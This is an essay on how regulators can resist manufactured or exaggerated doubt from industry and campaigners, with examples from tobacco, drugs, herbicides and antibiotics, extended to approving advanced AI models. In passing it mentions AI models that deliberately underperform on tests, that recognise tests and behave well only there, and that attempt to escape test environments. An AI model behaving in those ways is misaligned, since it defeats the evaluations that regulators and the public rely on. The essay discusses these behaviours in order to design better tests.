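Suppose a drug company's petition costs $500,000 to prepare and each day without a cheaper rival is worth $1 million to the company. The petition breaks even on average if it has a one-in-300 chance of delaying the rival by 150 days. The tobacco companies gained from delay in much the same way.

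The people who sued over herbicides wanted the spraying to end, so a few years of delay were only a partial success for them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence ask for delay openly, so nobody has to infer from their behaviour that they want it.

The way these groups respond to the offer of a quick answer can help tell them apart. A company that profits from each day of doubt loses by accepting, while a worried neighbour should welcome the offer. The response is only a clue, because a critic may have good reason to distrust a hurried study. Greenpeace, for example, complained that the British trials grew GM crops on each field for just one year, although farmers might grow GM maize in the same field every year.

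### Campaigners with nothing to sell

The campaign against smoking provides the best evidence against assuming that groups with no product to sell exaggerate less. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher, had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. His 2007 paper, *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, examined his own side's claims about brief exposure to secondhand smoke.

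Action on Smoking and Health, an American campaign group, said that 30 minutes of drifting smoke could raise a nonsmoker's risk of a fatal heart attack to that of a smoker. It attributed this claim to the Centers for Disease Control, a government agency. The agency had actually said that 30 minutes of exposure changed the function of the artery lining about as much as smoking did. In the underlying experiment, the nonsmokers' resting blood flow to the heart did not change. A single high-fat meal can also impair the artery lining for up to four hours, but nobody treats this as evidence that one meal causes heart attacks in healthy people.

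Many other health groups made similar claims, and the New York City health department put one in a newspaper advertisement. Siegel accepted that brief exposure might endanger people who already had severe heart disease, but he objected that the groups were warning everyone.

The groups spread exaggerated doubt about the safety of brief exposure, though they had little commercial reason to. They may have wanted members, donations or a political victory. They may also have thought that a good cause excused an inaccurate claim, or misread the research.

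The campaigners' exaggeration was still less serious than the industry's, because they overstated a real danger that the companies denied. Long-term exposure to smoke causes heart disease that kills an estimated 23,000 to 70,000 people a year in the United States. Siegel looked for inaccurate claims and did not count the accurate ones, so we can't use his examples to judge how often campaigners exaggerate or whether companies do it more.

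Counting citations would not answer this either. Civil society groups cited more than businesses did in comments on American AI policy, but the antismoking groups also cited real research, and it did not support their claims.

### How philosophers identify harmful dissent

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) looked for a way to identify harmful dissent without having to prove what anyone privately believes. They discuss the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a major climate report. The offer looks wrong, but it is hard to say why. Scientists often set out to find a particular result, and wanting money or fame can lead them to try approaches that others have neglected. Some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove that a particular sceptic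 does not.

Biddle and Leuschner therefore propose that dissent from a hypothesis harms science if four conditions all hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of the public.
4. The risks to producers and to the public fall largely on different people.

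Some studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, illustrate a violation of standards. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked the chemical to harm, and no industry-funded study did. Some of the industry's studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although the chemical's harm is associated with its similarity to oestrogen. Experts convened by a US government programme had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance under test. A reader can see that these studies broke that standard without knowing why the researchers chose the rats.

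In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that such criteria are flawed and that acting on them could make matters worse. Miller describes two of their objections. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt that childhood vaccines are safe, do not meet the third condition because their claims hurt drug companies. The second condition is also hard to apply because the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. In a dispute over past temperatures, for example, critics discarded as noise a pattern that climate scientists regarded as evidence of warming.

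The objection that such criteria silence useful critics is serious, as Siegel's treatment shows. After he questioned the 30-minute claim, colleagues accused him of taking tobacco money, and he was expelled from a tobacco policy email list. He says nobody answered his scientific arguments.

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions would not necessarily have protected him. If he was wrong about brief exposure, people could die. His argument also favoured bars and tobacco companies over their customers, and the two groups bear different risks. Only the condition about scientific standards distinguishes him from an industry apologist, so the result depends on who decides whether he broke those standards, and on the email list the people deciding disagreed with him.

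Intemann and de Melo-Martin (2018), in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, prefer building justified trust between scientists and the public to targeting dissenting views. That might make false doubts less damaging in the long run, but a regulator who receives a petition still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### A tobacco claim and a herbicide claim

The cigarette companies' main claim was that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. Wrongly rejecting the link would lead to many deaths, and the companies protected their sales while their customers bore the risk. By the time R.J. Reynolds was advertising "an open controversy", the claim also violated any reasonable scientific standard, so it met all four conditions. Miller treats the whole campaign from the mid-1950s as a model case, but the claim is harder to condemn in January 1954, when scientists had not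 yet reached a consensus. The conditions identify manufactured doubt more reliably once the science has settled, but regulators need less help by then.

On the other side, opponents of herbicide spraying in Oregon disputed the government's assumption that some level of exposure was safe. If they were wrong, the public would lose some timber, which would not be a very severe harm. Their experts had respectable evidence, so they did not clearly violate any standard. They also put the public's safety ahead of the producers' interests, which is the reverse of the third condition. Their claim is therefore not objectionable under these conditions, which seems right.

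But the opponents would not have met the third condition even if their evidence had been terrible. The antismoking groups did misuse a study, and they don't meet it either. Biddle and Leuschner offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for harmful dissent, so not meeting them doesn't prove that a claim is sound. Still, a regulator who relied on them would catch bad arguments for an industry and miss equally bad ones against it.

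One fix is to ignore who benefits. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that harmful dissent consists of skewed science that spreads effectively to the public, whatever the agenda behind it.

Miller replaces the four conditions with three, any one of which is enough to make dissent inappropriate. The dissent may come from a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying. It may distribute the risks of error unfairly. Or it may use a standard of evidence that can't separate real effects from chance, or one that its users know will probably rule out certain results in advance.

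The condition about evidence applies to doubts about safety as well as doubts about harm. The tobacco companies kept asking for proof, but no study seemed able to satisfy them. Greenpeace wrote that it opposed GM crops because "something could go catastrophically wrong", and it named no experiment that could remove this worry. Its argument about maize was much better. In the British trials, farmers sprayed atrazine, a harsh weedkiller, on the ordinary maize but not on the GM maize. Greenpeace pointed out that American farmers used atrazine on GM maize too, which could cancel the benefit to wildlife. Researchers could test this by spraying some GM maize with atrazine and counting the weeds.

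Miller's fairness condition is harder to use, because the two sides may disagree about which mistake would hurt whom. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the treatment makes patients ill. Miller would side with the view more likely to rest on knowledge, and he treats agreement among a varied group of experts who draw on several kinds of evidence as a sign of knowledge. This test works well for HIV but would not help much with advanced AI, because prominent experts disagree widely about the risk.

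### Judging the doubt or the doubter

Whoever applies a rule that blocks activities should judge a doubt by its content, not by the motive for raising it. Proof of motive usually comes too late, as it did for tobacco, where the documents came out forty years after the campaign began. Motive is also a poor guide to the truth. Biovail profited from questioning the safety of generic Wellbutrin, and the FDA later found that one generic version was not equivalent to the original. The antismoking groups had a far better cause but were still wrong about the heart attacks.

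For any doubt, the regulator can ask what result would remove it, how someone could obtain that result and how much it would change the estimated risk. She can also ask developers what result would make them raise their own risk estimate. A doubt that nobody can test may still be correct, but it should count for less than one that an experiment could settle, because if untestable doubts were enough to block an activity, they would block every activity.

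Judging each claim separately can miss a one-sided selection of genuine studies, which can mislead even if each study would pass inspection. The regulator therefore has to look at all the studies, including those that nobody sent her. It helps to know what each party stands to gain, which is much easier to establish than what it believes. A financial interest is a good reason to ask for unpublished studies, though it doesn't refute any study. Motives matter more when a court has to decide whether to punish someone for fraud.

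## Designs that resist gaming from both sides

A regulator who wants to see every study has to get some from people who would rather keep them private. One way is to assume the worst about anything a party could show but doesn't. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this can lead parties to disclose nearly everything.

### Assuming the worst about withheld results

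In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but a sensible customer will wonder what the salesman has left out.

Suppose five developers have each measured the yearly risk of a serious accident with their product, and the results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10,000. They can't fake a result, but they can keep it private. If nobody publishes, the regulator has to assume the average risk, 3 in 10,000, for each of them. The developers with 1 and 2 gain by publishing. The average among the other three is then 4, so the developer with 3 publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 4.5, so the developer with 4 also publishes. Only the developer with 5 stays silent, and everyone can work out its result.

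This limits gaming by whoever holds the data, usually the developer.

The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the results exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer never measured its risk. The developers with 4 and 5 can now hide among those that never looked, and the average risk of a silent developer is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.7 ≈ 3.4

The regulator treats both of them as better than they are, at the expense of developers that honestly have nothing to publish.

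Regulators can fix much of this by requiring researchers to register studies before starting them, which makes missing results visible. The industry researcher who stopped counting dead ladybirds after seven days would have had to state in advance how long he planned to count. But registration also gives developers who expect a bad result a reason not to start the study, so regulators must also require certain studies.

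If nobody has the information, a regulator can't infer anything from silence. Assuming the worst anyway amounts to applying a disqualification rule again. That can still be useful when the information is obtainable, as when the capital charge for unmodelled risks gave banks a reason to look for real prices. But the risk that a future AI system causes human extinction may be impossible to measure, in which case assuming the worst blocks the activity without producing any evidence.

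### An evidence test for doubts

The European Union's courts have tried to exclude unsupported doubts. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned four antibiotics as additives in animal feed. Farmers had been using low doses of them to make animals gain weight faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, pass the resistance on to people and make related medicines useless.

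Pfizer sued. It was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the four antibiotics. It had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and had not advised a ban. Pfizer accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk".

The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the court held that a government may not base a ban on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. But the government doesn't need conclusive proof, or a full risk assessment when the data for one are missing. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), adds that the standard can't be zero risk.

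The Council could overrule its scientific committee, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges pointed to three studies that supported a link between the feed additive and resistance in people. The committee had to give reasons too. When Denmark sent in a new experiment on live rats, the committee replied only that it contained nothing new, and the judges refused to count this unexplained reply as a scientific opinion.

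The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, went a little further. It upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, based on evidence about related antibiotics, although the committee had never given an opinion on that product.

This test limits exaggeration by opponents, much as the American credible-evidence test of 1986 did. It is fairly lenient, because the judges checked only whether the Council had made a manifest error, and they might well have upheld a decision to leave virginiamycin on the market. *Pfizer* therefore helps to define when a government *may* act on a doubt, but it is little help in deciding when a doubt *must* stop an activity, which a disqualification rule would also have to specify.

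Many warnings about AI would pass the test in *Pfizer*. Someone who fears that a future model will attack hospital networks can cite the break-in at Hugging Face and the unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, just as the Council could cite related antibiotics. A warning that a superintelligence would kill everyone would have more difficulty passing. Parts of it have some experimental support, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests. Other parts, such as a system's ability to keep control of armies and governments, have none. The judges in *Pfizer* could also rely on antibiotic resistance that doctors had already seen around the world. A court applying the same test could reasonably dismiss the extinction warning as conjecture, even though it might be correct.

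A regulator can reduce this problem by treating doubts about the danger separately from doubts about the developer's evidence. A critic who says a safety test could miss a hidden ability should have to show that similar tests have missed abilities before, but not that this model has one, because the developer is claiming the bound. The developer's reassurances need the same scrutiny, since "nobody has ever seen this happen" is weak evidence about a system nobody has built. Critics also need access to the model, or they will fail the evidence requirement simply because they can't run the experiments.

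### Making bluffs expensive

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, starts from the observation that bad ideas are almost free. Anyone can think up thousands of useless school reforms, and a few of them will look good in a trial by luck. In his model, the person proposing an innovation knows whether it is any good and the regulator doesn't. A trial costs *c*, approval is worth *b*, and a bad innovation has a probability *A* of passing. Its proponent stays away if

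A × b < c

If an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing and approval is worth $1 billion, testing must cost more than $50 million to deter its developer. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates and colleagues warn that a regulator who ignores the profit motive may attract so many bluffing developers that worthless products overrun the system.

Real drug trials are close to this line. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) cites an estimate that the median trial used to support approval costs $48 million, and compares three simplified versions of the FDA's standard. The table applies these versions to a useless drug that would earn $1 billion if approved. A "5% result" is one that a useless drug would produce by chance one time in 20.

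| What the company must show | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected reward | Cost of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% result in both of two trials | 0.25% | $2.5 million | $96 million |
| A 1% result in one trial | 1% | $10 million | $48 million |
| A 5% result in either of two trials | 9.75% | $97.5 million | $96 million |

Bluffing is profitable only under the last version, which resembles accelerated approval, and even there only slightly. For a drug worth $5 billion, the 1% test would also fail to deter bluffing.

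In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculated that an average Phase III trial, the large trial before approval, could pass about 15% of useless drugs and still deter companies that know their drug is useless. But many companies don't know whether their drug works. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), a follow-up by Bates and colleagues, suggests setting the error rate at a quarter of the cost divided by the reward. With a cost of $50 million and a reward of $1 billion, that is 1.25%. A company won't pay for the trial unless it sees at least a 5% chance of approval. If its expectations are accurate on average, useless drugs make up at most 1.25/5, or a quarter, of the approvals, which would be unacceptable if the failures were catastrophes.

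The sums also become enormous for AI. If approval of a leading model were worth $100 billion and an unsafe one had a 5% chance of passing, testing would have to cost more than $5 billion to deter its developer. The chance may be far higher than 5%, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might pass 90% of the time. Testing would then have to cost more than $90 billion. The approach also fails to deter a developer that sincerely believes its unsafe product is safe. The Reactor Safety Study's team, for example, would have paid for any test the regulator named.

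A similar calculation applies to opponents. As an illustration, suppose that challengers have to pay a deposit, which they lose if the regulator finds their challenge baseless. A rival company gains $50 million from the delay whatever the outcome, and a baseless challenge loses its deposit 90% of the time. To deter it, the deposit *D* has to satisfy

0.9 × D > $50 million

so it must exceed about $56 million. A drug company could pay that. A university biologist with a real worry could not, even if she were almost certain to get the money back. The regulator might exempt people with no commercial interest, but a company could then pay one of them to file for it, so the exemption would need a rule like the one that makes FDA petitioners name their funders.

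It is usually better to make the delay less valuable. If a challenge holds up the product for 15 days instead of 150, the rival gains only $5 million and the deposit needed falls to about $5.6 million. The 2007 petition reform went further by ending the delay in most cases, so a deposit would have almost nothing left to deter. Deposits also work poorly on campaigners who believe they are preventing a catastrophe, because no plausible sum would matter more to them than preventing it.

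### Outside estimators and calibration questions

If both sides gain by misstating a number, a third party can estimate it. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, got a less reassuring result from Astra than OpenAI did, though their tests differed.

An estimator who depends on one side for work isn't really independent. The consulting firm that apparently wrote much of the Galveston impact statement worked for the applicants. A regulator can assign estimators at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. It is harder to find people who understand the most advanced AI systems but have never worked, and will never work, for the companies that build them.

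Independent experts may also be bad at stating their uncertainty. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests how well they do this before using their answers. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low number, 50% for the middle one and 95% for the high one. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect about 1 true value below the low number, 9 between the low and middle numbers, 9 between the middle and high numbers, and 1 above the high number.

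| | Below the low number | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high number | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expert A** | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| **Expert B** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

Cooke's calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Cooke multiplies it by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that an expert can't earn a high weight by answering "between zero and a billion" every time. Expert B's ranges were supposed to contain 90% of the true values, but half fell outside them. If Experts A and B gave equally narrow ranges, A's opinion would count about 4,500 times as much as B's.

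This method reduces both false precision and exaggerated doubt, because an expert who always gives very narrow or very wide ranges loses influence. But it checks only questions with known answers. An expert who wants AI banned, or wants to help a developer, can answer 20 checkable questions honestly and then slant the answer to one that can't be checked. Even an honest expert who is well calibrated about next year's cyberattacks may be badly calibrated about extinction. Similarly, the German banks' estimates were much better for common defaults than for rare ones.

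### Paid advocates before a neutral judge

A neutral investigator may also have little reason to look hard for evidence. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in their 1999 paper *Advocates* that two partisans can do better than one neutral investigator when the regulator can base rewards only on the final decision.

Suppose that a search for evidence of danger has a 60% chance of finding something, and so does a search for evidence of safety. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the default outcome stands. The regulator pays an investigator a bonus when the evidence changes the default. By searching on one side only, the investigator earns the bonus 60% of the time. Searching on both sides brings the chance of finding exactly one kind of evidence to

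2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

so the extra work lowers the investigator's pay. Now suppose one advocate earns a bonus if the regulator decides the product is dangerous, and another if she decides it is safe. Each has a 24% chance of winning if both search, and no chance without searching. Both therefore have a reason to work, and the judge hears about both kinds of evidence.

Giving each side an advocate is attractive under a disqualification rule because each advocate gains by exposing the other's exaggerations. A publicly paid advocate for the critics would also help a biologist who can't afford a deposit. But the advocate arguing that the activity is dangerous needs the same access to the model as the developer's staff, or the contest will be one-sided.

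Advocates also select evidence. The propagandist in the model by Weatherall and colleagues forwarded only genuine studies and still misled the policy makers. A judge who knows she is hearing from partisans can allow for this, especially if she also has a register of every study, but she has to understand the science well enough to see what is missing. When there is no evidence to find, the advocates can offer only arguments, and the judge has to fall back on the default.

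### Writing the disaster first and pricing it later

Outside estimators can assess only the dangers that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories about catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, then commission another story.

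The idea of estimating losses from a detailed scenario comes from an American terrorism insurance exercise. Insurers had to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, which spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium on a light south-west wind. In one scenario written for AI, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a school or company laboratory and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars.

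The stories make it harder for a developer to leave a danger out. Suppose one describes an event that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $500 billion in damage, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. If an analyst without the stories would think of this event only 20% of the time, her estimate would omit an average of $400 million in expected losses a year.

On the other side, people who write frightening stories don't get to decide how probable they are. Carpenter and colleagues consider a story alarming enough to make a regulator ban or delay AI, and argue that sceptical underwriters could give it a much lower probability. This is plausible, but their mathematics assumes part of the result by supposing that underwriters make smaller errors when estimating the frequency of bigger disasters. They give no data for this, and the opposite could easily be true,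 since underwriters have had the least practice with the biggest disasters.

They also assume that underwriters' errors in estimating damage average out to zero. They admit that an imagined catastrophe offers "no reality check", and treat this as a reason for a wider range of uncertainty. Gaming would produce errors that are all in the same direction, and repeating the exercise would not remove them. For example, an insurer hoping to sell expensive cover to AI companies has a reason to make the risk look large.

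Someone has to check the stories for overlap before adding up their probabilities, or critics could raise the estimated risk just by writing more. If critics submit ten stories, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance, the total is about 1 in 1,000 if the stories describe different events, but still 1 in 10,000 if they are versions of one plot. Carpenter and colleagues also warn regulators not to adopt the harshest restriction merely because a writer has imagined the end of the world. Under a disqualification rule, an imagined disaster with no agreed probability could lead to that restriction.

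### Agreeing in advance what would settle a doubt

The regulator in Tetenov's model announces the test before anyone runs a trial. People with a bad product will stay away only if they know what they have to pass. Announcing the test first also stops either side from changing the standard once the results are in.

Suppose a developer and its critics disagree about whether a model will try to escape from a test environment. They might agree that 300 independent runs without an attempt would settle the question, since that result puts a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the chance of an attempt per run. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the model has a 4.9% chance of passing by luck.

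Now suppose it makes one attempt, and the developer asks to continue. With one failure, the same limit needs 474 runs, so the developer proposes another 174. This sounds fair, but the model now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing by luck rises to

4.9% + 2.6% = 7.5%

A developer that can keep extending the test will do even better. Critics can also exploit extensions by demanding more runs after a clean result. Agreeing in advance on when testing ends prevents both, and the agreement can allow extensions as long as the calculation includes them from the start. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) is one of a growing number of papers on this kind of problem, some of which cover tests that run in stages.

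Companies choose how much evidence to collect, which complicates setting the standard. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds that under some cost conditions, loosening the standard can make a company less likely to pass. A company facing an easier test may decide that a smaller trial is good enough.

A deadline prevents either side from waiting forever, but it favours the side that gets its way if time runs out without a decision. An opponent can keep raising new objections until the deadline if the default is to stop, and a developer can wait until the last day to hand over its data if the default is to go ahead. The clock should therefore stop while the regulator waits for a document that only the developer has, and a late objection should count only if it relies on new information, although both sides will then argue about what is new.

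Advance agreement fails for a doubt that no test can settle. It can also fail when the test is too slow or its result is unclear, as Anthropic found with biological risks. The two sides therefore also have to agree on what happens in those cases. Otherwise the default applies, as it would have without an agreement.

### Smaller consequences for small differences

Suppose a rule blocks products whose accident risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year, and approval is worth $1 billion to the developer. A developer whose honest estimate is 1.1 in 10,000 gains $1 billion by reporting 0.9. A regulator could instead allow the product and charge the developer for the expected damage. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the charge is $11 million at the honest estimate and $9 million at the false one, so the lie gains the developer $2 million instead of $1 billion. An opponent who exaggerates the risk from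 0.9 to 1.1 in 10,000 adds $2 million to the developer's charge but can no longer block the product.

A developer can still save money by greatly understating its risk. Reporting a risk of 10 in 10,000 as 0.1 in 10,000 cuts the charge from $100 million to $1 million. Banks had a similar sliding scale, and German banks still reported risks that were far too low. A graded system therefore needs something like the banks' output floor, which limits how much anyone can save with a low estimate.

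Regulators can also add a safety margin, but if developers know that the regulator multiplies every estimate by ten, a dishonest one can divide by ten first. A margin based on each developer's past errors, close to what the EU's Code of Practice suggests, is harder to cancel because a developer that keeps underestimating risk will face a larger margin next time.

Staged approval limits how many people use a product at first. If 1,000 people use a system for a month without a serious incident, the 95% upper limit on the risk of one is 0.3% per person per month. The regulator might then allow 10,000 users. At the upper limit, they could have 30 incidents in the next month, which may be tolerable if an incident is a leaked password. The stages also give critics a less drastic remedy, since the regulator can respond to a fairly good doubt by holding the system at 10,000 users instead of withdrawing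 it.

Staged approval would be a poor way to approve something that could start a pandemic, because one of the first 1,000 users might be enough to start it. Some dangers also appear only at scale, or only when a skilled attacker gets access, so a first stage without incidents would reveal little about them. Staged approval also weakens the deterrent against bluffing if a developer can make good money from an early stage whose test is easy to pass.

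### Combining the designs

Several of these designs make up for each other's weaknesses. Registration makes it harder for advocates to hide studies that hurt their case. Outside estimators can run the tests that both sides agreed on, and graded consequences make it less worthwhile to fight over every result. For a new AI model, a regulator might require the developer to register its tests and agree with a publicly paid critic on what would count as a pass. Estimators chosen by neither side would then run the tests, and the result would determine how widely the developer could release the model.

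Other combinations work against each other:

- An evidence test excludes conjecture, while scenario writers produce it deliberately. The regulator could use the stories to choose which tests to require, and block a product only when some evidence supports the danger.
- High testing costs deter bluffers but also discourage research. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* mentions a model in which the regulator pays part of the cost of experiments. That may bring more useful evidence, but it also makes bluffing cheaper.
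- Publishing everything helps outsiders find mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues point out that it can also help attackers, and that a hostile AI system might choose an attack that nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some of the stories secret, which means that fewer people can check them.

Governments and companies have tried most of these ideas separately, though often on harms much smaller than a global catastrophe:

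| Design | Where people have tried it | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the worst about missing information | Bank capital for risks without enough prices | Only financial losses |
| Evidence test | EU antibiotics ban, American environmental statements since 1986 | Yes, including unlikely disasters in the American statements |
| Costly tests | Drug trials | No |
| Experts weighted by calibration | Nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions | Yes |
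| Opposing advocates | Lawsuits, such as the one over the Galveston oil port | Sometimes, without public funding for the critics |
| Scenarios and underwriting | Terrorism insurance | Yes, but the Atlanta exercise covered losses, not probabilities |
| Evidence agreed in advance | Drug trials, and OpenAI's "canary" tests for cyberattacks | Partly, and OpenAI chose its own tests |
| Graded consequences | Bank capital, extra safeguards for AI models | Yes, as in the limited release of Astra's cyber abilities |

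It is hard to tell whether a design worked on a catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe probably would not have happened while the design was in use anyway. Most of the evidence that a design reduces gaming comes from drug and bank regulation, where regulators see many decisions and can learn from the bad ones. Graded consequences would make exaggeration less worthwhile for both sides, but they also stop working when a single failure would be irreversible. The regulator then still has to approve or block the activity, and the default outcome still applies if the evidence is inconclusive.
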